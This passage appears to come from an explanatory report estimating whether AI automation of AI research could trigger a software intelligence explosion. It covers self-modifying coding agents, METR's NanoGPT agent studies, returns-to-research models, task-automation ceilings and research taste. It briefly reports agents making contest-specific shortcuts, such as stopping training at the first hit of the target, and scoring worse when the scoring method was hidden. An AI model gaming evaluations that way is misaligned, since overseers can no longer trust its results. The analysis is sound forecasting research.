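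The experiment started with one coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two basic tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the new version on programming problems and kept it if it could still edit code. Agents could change their tools and ways of working, but not the model's weights or the process that picked agents and maintained the archive.

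On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. It had acquired finer editing tools, and it made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 problems that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. The gain on the full test was nearly a third smaller, which is a good reason to distrust scores from the problems a system used to improve itself.

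The most important evidence about recursion comes from a comparison run in which the original agent did all the rewriting, no matter how good its successors became. The agents in that run improved at first, but the gains quickly tapered off. The full system did better, which suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

Much of the gain probably came from the weakness of the starting tools, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple. When they used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved only 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems with the original tools but 59.5 percent with the evolved ones. The original tools wasted most of both models' ability, much as the Python program wasted most of the server's speed. Once the tools are good, further gains are limited by the model, which stays fixed. After two weeks of computing, the best agent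 roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but not the best commercial ones.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, since a mediocre agent can have excellent successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. This comes closer to full recursion because the system can improve its method of improvement.

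### AI agents in the NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chips and the target accuracy are fixed, but contestants may change almost everything else, so entries can combine faster code with better training methods. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, analysed 77 successive records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas that contributors copied directly from elsewhere multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted ideas by 3, and new inventions by 1.6. At least one invention, a training method called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models.

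Four of the records credit an AI agent along with a person. They were real improvements, and one agent found a bug that people had missed for months, but METR judged none of the ideas to be deep. Most of the recent human entries weren't deep either. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the AI entries.

A second study by METR (2026), published in July, tested agents more systematically. METR asked how much one could spend on an agent before the same money would achieve more if spent on people, an amount it calls the agent's expenditure horizon. It estimated that each 1 percent cut in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

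Six models then worked on the record from March 2026, each with 32 AI chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR reran their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, was only noise. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. Their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 percent.

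The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. The good changes included GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data. Others suited only this contest, such as stopping training as soon as the model first hit the target. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings slightly, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants.

The dollar figures are rough. If each 1 percent costs people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and at $1,000 it falls to $120. The setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, though METR thinks a cheaper setup probably wouldn't have increased the agents' largest gain. The study didn't test people and agents working together, which might do much better than either alone. Companies have also released stronger models since July.

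One finding favours an explosion. As training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human work needed for each further 1 percent improvement stayed about the same. In the Jones model, this puts β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, close to zero. If that held across AI research, progress would accelerate even if extra researchers helped only a little. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The estimate also covers only one doubling of speed and relies on guesses about how long people worked.

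METR explains the agents' results by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach and then slows down, while people can reach higher branches. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked the low fruit. This is a third reason for stalling, besides the limits of the chip and the parts of the code that nobody has improved.

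GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real gains, while newer models found gains of 1 to 1.5 percent from the same starting point, so progress could resume each time a stronger model arrives. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve quickly at some kinds of optimisation and not at others, which would then limit further self-improvement. For example, a model that became excellent at writing kernels but no better at inventing training methods would soon run out of kernels worth rewriting.

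## Estimate the returns to software research

In the Jones model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A fully automated loop would speed up if r is above 1. No such loop exists yet, and the gains AI has made so far don't show whether one would speed up, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did almost all the work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, those doublings last three months and four and a half months, so progress slows down. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles,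 which makes r about 0.63. If the work grew by only 50% each time, ideas would still get harder to find, but the second doubling would take three papers and six weeks, and r would be about 1.7.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The basic method has three steps:

1. Measure how fast software efficiency grew, usually from how much less compute it took each year to get the same result.
2. Measure how fast research effort grew over the same years.
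3. Express both as doublings per year, and divide the first by the second.

If efficiency quadruples each year while effort doubles, r is 2, because efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort. If efficiency grows tenfold and effort threefold, r is 3.32 doublings divided by 1.58, or 2.1. A common mistake is to divide the multiples themselves, which in this case gives 3.3.

The method follows from the equation for the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If that rate has been steady, the rise in R^λ must have exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

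This gives only the ratio of λ to β, which is enough to tell whether a loop would speed up, but not how quickly.

### How much harder ideas get to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared progress with research effort in the US economy and in several industries. They found that a constant rate of progress took more and more research. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, and their own method gives 0.32. With an r of 0.32, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about a quarter.

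Computer chips have a much higher r. Transistor counts doubled 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times, which makes r about 5. Forethought cites similar values for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, but warns that they may be somewhat too high. Because r is far below 1 for the whole economy and far above 1 for chips, we can't infer from Bloom's finding whether it is above 1 for AI software.

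The estimate for the US economy is also uncertain. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise so smoothly together that 66 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. The estimate of r is reasonable if one already believes that more research brings more progress. Most people do, but Bloom's team may still have counted the wrong research.

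### Estimates for software

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, keep unusually good records of its strength over time and the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues found that its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a model to the whole history, they got an r of 0.83.

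Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth fails here because progress hadn't settled to a steady rate. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, and it also jumped suddenly in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The simple method can therefore give a young field an r well above 1 when the true value is below 1.

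Most areas of software have no such records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in that area.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
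| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

A field can have high returns to research even if it progresses slowly. Linear programming improved far more slowly than image recognition, but its r may still be above 1, because the number of people working on it grew even more slowly. The ranges are wide because each row rests on a single average growth rate. To get any range at all, the researchers had to assume in advance which values of r were plausible, and they chose a very loose assumption, with a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.

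In 2025 Anson Ho, one of the three, and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to language models and made new estimates for two of the other fields. Chan and colleagues rely on these results. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for image recognition, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the language model interval is entirely above 1, by a narrow margin.

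Three central estimates above 1 are some evidence for acceleration, but much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. All three use the same model and count authors in the same way, so one mistake could bias them all in the same direction. Their average λ is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. The ratio of λ to β may still be about right, but forecasts of speed that use the two separately, such as Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration within about 18 months, are less reliable.

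Forethought also tried a cruder check on algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which suggests an r of 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, and Forethought puts little weight on this figure.

### The choice of efficiency measure

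For the language models that matter most, the estimated r depends heavily on which estimate of software progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues list five, and the table shows the r that each implies if research effort triples every year, roughly as they assume.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
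| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues use 3 times a year in their own calculation, which puts r exactly on the threshold.

The highest figure is Ho's best guess in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho gives an 80 percent range of a factor of 2 to 50 a year. If effort triples each year, r is between 0.6 and 3.6 across that range.

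The range is so wide because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on the tests used to compare them. Often only a handful of models reach the same score. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but require other assumptions. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given time, and Whitfill argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

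The estimated rate also depends on which ability one measures. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. If it had fallen 10-fold a year, the total would have been ten million-fold. Both rates could be correct, since matching an old, weak model is a different task from matching a recent one.

All the figures in the table measure training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute inference takes. If training takes half as much compute, a company can train a better model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the improvement is worth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore gives the most weight to an estimate based on inference, in which the compute needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test falls 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates based on training lowers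 the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and dividing the two figures by 2.3 gives an r of about 1.4 and 1.1 respectively.

Both growth rates need to cover the same years. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort is therefore probably growing much faster than it was when researchers made most of these efficiency estimates. Combining old efficiency figures with new effort figures would underestimate r.

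### Errors in both directions

Measuring research effort by counting authors can make r too high or too low. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from image recognition, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for progress. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing group grew compared with the group counted. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so leaving it out makes effort seem to grow too fast and r too low. If efficiency triples each year and a narrow count of researchers doubles, r is 1.6. If a broader count grew only 1.5-fold, r would be 2.7. Leaving out a fast-growing group would make r too high. Rapid hiring can also lower the average quality of researchers, in which case real effort grew more slowly than the headcount and r is higher than it appears.

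Growth in computing power probably makes estimates of r too high. Companies were buying many more chips throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to software appear only in very large training runs. Without more chips, the same researchers might have achieved much less.

Leaving out post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful one, has the opposite effect. Forethought notes that a single improvement at this stage, or in the tools around a model, often raises performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute. Ho estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and maths tests. But the people who made these improvements should also be counted as research effort, so the error in r is smaller than it would be if only the gains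 were missing.

Better data can make gains in software efficiency look larger than they are. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute makes software seem more than 30 times as efficient, but the large model had to be trained first. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data. If that spending has grown faster than the rest of their research spending, estimates that leave it out will understate the growth in research effort and overstate r.

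Forethought tried to allow for some of these errors. It started from estimates of efficiency and raised r, perhaps by a factor of two, for post-training and other gains outside the training algorithm. It then raised r by perhaps another factor of two because new abilities can matter more than doing the same work with less compute, just as one brilliant researcher may find things that any number of mediocre ones would miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because a software-only loop would have no new chips. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range includes both a loop that fades and one that accelerates strongly.

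Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not hold after AI automates research. Economists have mostly tested the Jones model on research that grew by a few percent a year, whereas AI could multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years. The model also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

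### Returns to labour and returns to everything

The most serious problem for the case that r is above 1 is that research effort includes both people and chips. Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. In a software-only loop, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so only the returns to labour matter. Chan and colleagues point out that these must be lower than the returns to all inputs together.

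Ho and Whitfill's second estimate shows how large the difference could be. Instead of counting papers, they looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimated that about two-thirds of its research spending went on compute, so they gave compute two-thirds of the weight:

- Research effort grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, in natural logarithms, or about 3.2-fold.
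- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or about threefold.
- Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.95 for all inputs together.

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by about 26 percent instead of 100 percent, because labour has only a third of the weight. The return to labour alone is then a third of 0.95, or about 0.3. The same correction lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The return to labour alone would exceed 1 only if r for all inputs were above 3. Even if efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the result for OpenAI would be only about 0.7.

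This calculation also relies on uncertain assumptions. It uses shares of spending as weights, which assumes that companies divide their money between people and chips in the most productive way, and that the weights would stay the same when AI labour became abundant. AI researchers might learn more from each experiment than people do, which would make chips less of a constraint. But if progress requires large experiments, chips would be a tighter constraint than the calculation suggests. Still, the historical data support the claim that r is above 1 much better when people and chips grow together than when labour grows alone. Ho concluded in 2026 that a software explosion had become less likely, though still possible.

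### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much progress comes from each. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much less they discover with fewer chips. A third would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones.

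The third has begun on a small scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared older and newer model designs by training them with different amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, their largest runs used about 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. They took the effect of better data from other studies instead of testing it, and didn't cover post-training. Repeating the work at full scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies could afford.

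No one seems to have run randomised experiments on research teams yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed them among the evidence they would most like to see, with each team given random amounts of labour and experiment compute. They noted that this would be expensive and suggested using AI agents instead of human teams to reduce the cost. METR's study of the NanoGPT contest came fairly close to this, but it gave every agent the same 32 chips, so it couldn't show what difference more chips would have made. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

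Some of the missing numbers wouldn't require an experiment, because AI companies already know how they divide their research budgets between staff, compute for experiments, and inference compute for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to inference, which would grow fastest as AI took over the research.

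## Allow for research tasks AI cannot yet do

The estimates of r apply to a loop in which AI does all the research. Today's AI can't do all of it, and running more copies doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. The Jones model leaves this out because it treats research effort as a single quantity. As Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this has the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model, from October 2026, splits research into tasks instead.

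### Research as a set of tasks

AI research includes writing training code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. In the model, people can do every task but AI can do only some. AI's capability is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The lab has a fixed number of researchers and chips, and uses both wherever they add most.

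If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, assuming that one excellent piece of work is worth several adequate ones. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a new task.

The tasks are complements, so neglecting one holds back the rest. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for the shortfall at all.

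Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and does them so cheaply that the supply of that work is unlimited. The researchers all move to the other 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. If σ is 0, research output rises 10-fold and no further. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it can rise about 370-fold, because the flood of AI work partly makes up for the scarce human work. The general formula is:

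highest possible increase in research output = (1 / share AI can't do)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is 1/0.39, or about 2.56, and 10^2.56 is about 370.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 1,070 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times | 1.2 million times |

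A lab would need a very large AI workforce to get near these ceilings. With 90 percent of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff would raise research output 68-fold, and 1,000 times would raise it about 207-fold. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, even the full 370-fold increase in output would make progress only 19 times as fast, and a 10-fold increase would make it about 3 times as fast.

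Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy. Similar models use 0.5 and 0.67, and all three values are based on evidence about how easily machines replace workers in general. Switching between 0.5 and 0.67 changes the ceiling at 90 percent automation more than tenfold, as the table shows.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough

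If efficiency keeps improving but AI never learns to do the last 10 percent of tasks, research output levels off at its ceiling. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As some work comes to need less effort, the work that still needs a lot increasingly limits overall progress.

Improving capability alone also fails to cause an intelligence explosion, because new abilities only spread the same chips over more tasks. A lab with 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 100 more never has more than 200 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks the AI learns. It is efficiency gains that enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one.

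For an explosion to occur, each doubling of cumulative research effort must therefore more than double both efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of times efficiency doubles the efficiency returns, and the number of times the ceiling doubles the capability returns. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates. The efficiency returns are the familiar r, measured on inference compute.

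An intelligence explosion doesn't require full automation of research, but the share of tasks that only people can do must fall fast enough. As that share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the ceiling on research speed keeps rising, even if the share never reaches zero.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the Jones model) identified similar factors for research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argued that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

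### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

No one outside the AI companies can observe what share of research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli inferred how fast it is growing from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and then goes as follows:

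1. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, or about 2.8 times a year.
2. Software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth, and larger training runs for the rest. With no new chips, the horizon would double about 1.3 times a year.
3. Each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, judging by how long METR's test tasks take people. After a year, software progress alone would leave 31 percent of it.
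4. With σ at 0.61, that raises the ceiling on research output about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Research staff at leading companies grew by about 1.24 doublings a year.

Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives capability returns of about 3.5 (3.45 in Tadepalli's more exact figures).

The 60 percent in step 3 is the weakest number here. It assumes that each time task length doubles, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than that falls by 60 percent. Tadepalli had measured human times for 96 tasks. Only 15 took more than four hours, which is where the fit begins, and none took more than 18.5. METR thinks 31 tasks in its set would take a person at least eight hours, but it has measured times for only five. The missing times probably make long tasks look rarer than they are. If Tadepalli starts the fit at two hours instead of four, each doubling automates about 40 percent of the remaining work.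 Starting it at one hour lowers that to about 30 percent.

About 74 percent of the hours in METR's measured tasks are in tasks longer than four hours. If that share falls by 60 percent each time task length doubles, less than 4 percent of research work is in tasks that take more than a 40-hour week. If it falls by 30 percent, about 22 percent is. Many research projects take months, so 4 percent looks low. Researchers can split a long project into short tasks, but deciding how to split it is also work, and AI may be unusually bad at it.

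Even so, the capability condition is fairly robust. Capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4 with the 30 percent figure, and to about 1.3 if tasks can't substitute for one another at all, but both values are still above 1. If both pessimistic assumptions hold, capability returns are only about 0.5, and there is no explosion no matter how cheap AI becomes.

The time a task takes a person is also sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Choosing what to investigate next might take an experienced researcher an hour and still be beyond a model that can complete day-long programming tasks. METR's tasks have a clear scope and a program to score the answer, so they involve little of this kind of judgment.

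Counting tasks directly would be better. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. The headline figure, reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), covers only one company, and Anthropic didn't publish the categories or their ratings. Epoch AI has proposed a shared catalogue of AI research tasks, modelled on the US government's database of occupations, but someone would still have to test how well AI does each task.

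### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both central estimates are above 1, but a 7 percent cut in efficiency returns would stop the acceleration.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range.

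| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The central estimate of capability returns, 3.45, is also somewhat high compared with the simulations' median of 2.01, because its values for substitution and for the rarity of long tasks are both towards the favourable end of their ranges.

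The safer conclusion is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

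The rate is so uncertain because its sources give different estimates. The estimate based on inference, which gives an r of about 1.4, comes from the prices of a few open models over less than two years. Another estimate counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs. It is about 9 percent a year, which on its own would put efficiency returns at about 0.1.

### Picking apples

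In Tadepalli's model, a larger AI workforce always adds something, even if only a little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, are more pessimistic. Their model is the source of METR's apple-picking comparison, in which agents add nothing once they have found every improvement within their reach. As a formula:

share of improvements left = h × e^(−a−p) + (1−h) × e^(−p)

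Here h is the share within the agents' reach, and a and p are the amounts of searching by agents and people.

Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements left. Agents can reach 40 of them and, for the same money, search five times as fast as people. A company that spends only on agents will never find the other 60. The best plan is to pay for agents until they have found 25 improvements, then pay for people. At that point, 15 improvements are still within the agents' reach and 75 remain in total. Since agents search five times as fast, the next dollar yields as many improvements whether it is spent on agents or people. After that, people find more improvements per dollar.

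Each new model therefore brings a jump in progress rather than a lasting increase in speed. Cunningham and Shetty add that progress might still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

Their evidence includes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026. Over about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes to code that trains a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy hadn't found these improvements by hand, but he didn't consider them novel research. Most were small adjustments to settings.

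Self-improvement can still take off when AI cannot do every research task, because each improvement can help the next model find harder ones. Progress sustains itself if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond what the current model can find. Each doubling of a model's time horizon must let it find enough improvements to more than double the next model's horizon. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents will do well on prompts and tools, where tests are cheap, and worse on pretraining, where testing an idea at full scale takes a long and expensive run. They call this part of their model a proof of concept and don't estimate how many improvements remain at each level of difficulty.

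Their model also assumes that agents are plentiful, so it has no counterpart to Tadepalli's efficiency condition. But in both models, an explosion depends on AI steadily becoming able to do kinds of research it can't do now. METR's NanoGPT study doesn't establish how much each generation of models expands the range of research the next can do.

### Research taste

Research taste is the ability people most often expect AI to lack. It means judging which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" as a reason human labour might remain a bottleneck.

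In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert responds sceptically to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes many times faster within a few years. Lambert argues that research depends on exploring data, building intuitions and risking large training runs on a hunch. While developing the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its maths. An AI agent working to raise a maths score would have had no reason to try those examples.

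A commenter who thinks an explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. *AI 2027* estimates that perfect AI programmers would make research only about five times as fast, and that people working without AI would need about five more years to build an AI that could also do the messy parts. So the two sides disagree mostly about how long AI will take to acquire taste.

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that progress would compound even if AI never acquired taste, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could spend their time on the small part of the work that involves choosing a direction. Tadepalli's model supports a very large speed-up from this arrangement, but not endless acceleration if the human share stays fixed. If that share stays at 5 percent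 of research, output can rise 20-fold with no substitution and about 2,000-fold with σ at 0.61. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim.

Others expect taste to drive the explosion. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sets out the argument. Once AI writes all the code, a lab is limited mainly by its chips for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates even without new chips or better programmers, which the paper calls a "taste-only singularity". Tadepalli's model leaves out this route, because it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that one task.

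*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Everyone had 40 hours on one chip. The score is how little computing a model needs to match the best expert on each problem.

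The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The apple-picking model would predict roughly this pattern if new AI models were mainly getting faster at finding the improvements within reach.

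Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions by originality. Most reused or combined known methods, some modified one, and none contained an invented component. None of the human solutions contained one either, so this doesn't prove that AI can't invent. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little to invent a new component.

A more revealing weakness is that one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance. Another is that the efficiency of two models fell by about half when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, although four problems are too few to be sure. Jaffe and Sherburn also set every problem themselves, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems, which is the part of taste that Anthropic and Lambert both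 single out.

*TasteVal* still matters for forecasts because earlier ones relied on guesses about how fast taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model, the estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments.

They also applied it to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. In that model, progress sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, and the estimated gain is about 9 percent, not counting taste. If AI runs the whole lab, adding taste would make progress self-sustaining for most plausible values. If a third of research spending still goes to people, adding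 taste would be enough for only the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

### Compute outside the model

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so both conditions could hold while the AI researchers waited for chips to test their ideas or train the next model. At the pessimistic end of one input, Tadepalli roughly accounts for experiments by counting their compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. That change alone lowers the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8.

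## Test whether a fixed stock of chips stops the loop

The most serious objection to an intelligence explosion from software alone is that nobody can tell whether a new idea for training AI works without testing it, and tests need chips. If the AI workforce keeps growing while the stock of chips stays fixed, eventually all the chips will be busy with experiments that nobody can design any better, and extra researchers will have no chips to use. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement will then take more experiments than the last, and progress will slow.

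AI companies spend as if experiments matter. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that most research compute goes to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models that companies never release. The final run, which produces the released model, comes at the end of this long search. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Companies that follow the leaders can't skip the search either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

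### How much unlimited labour could add

The damage from a shortage of chips depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = (α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

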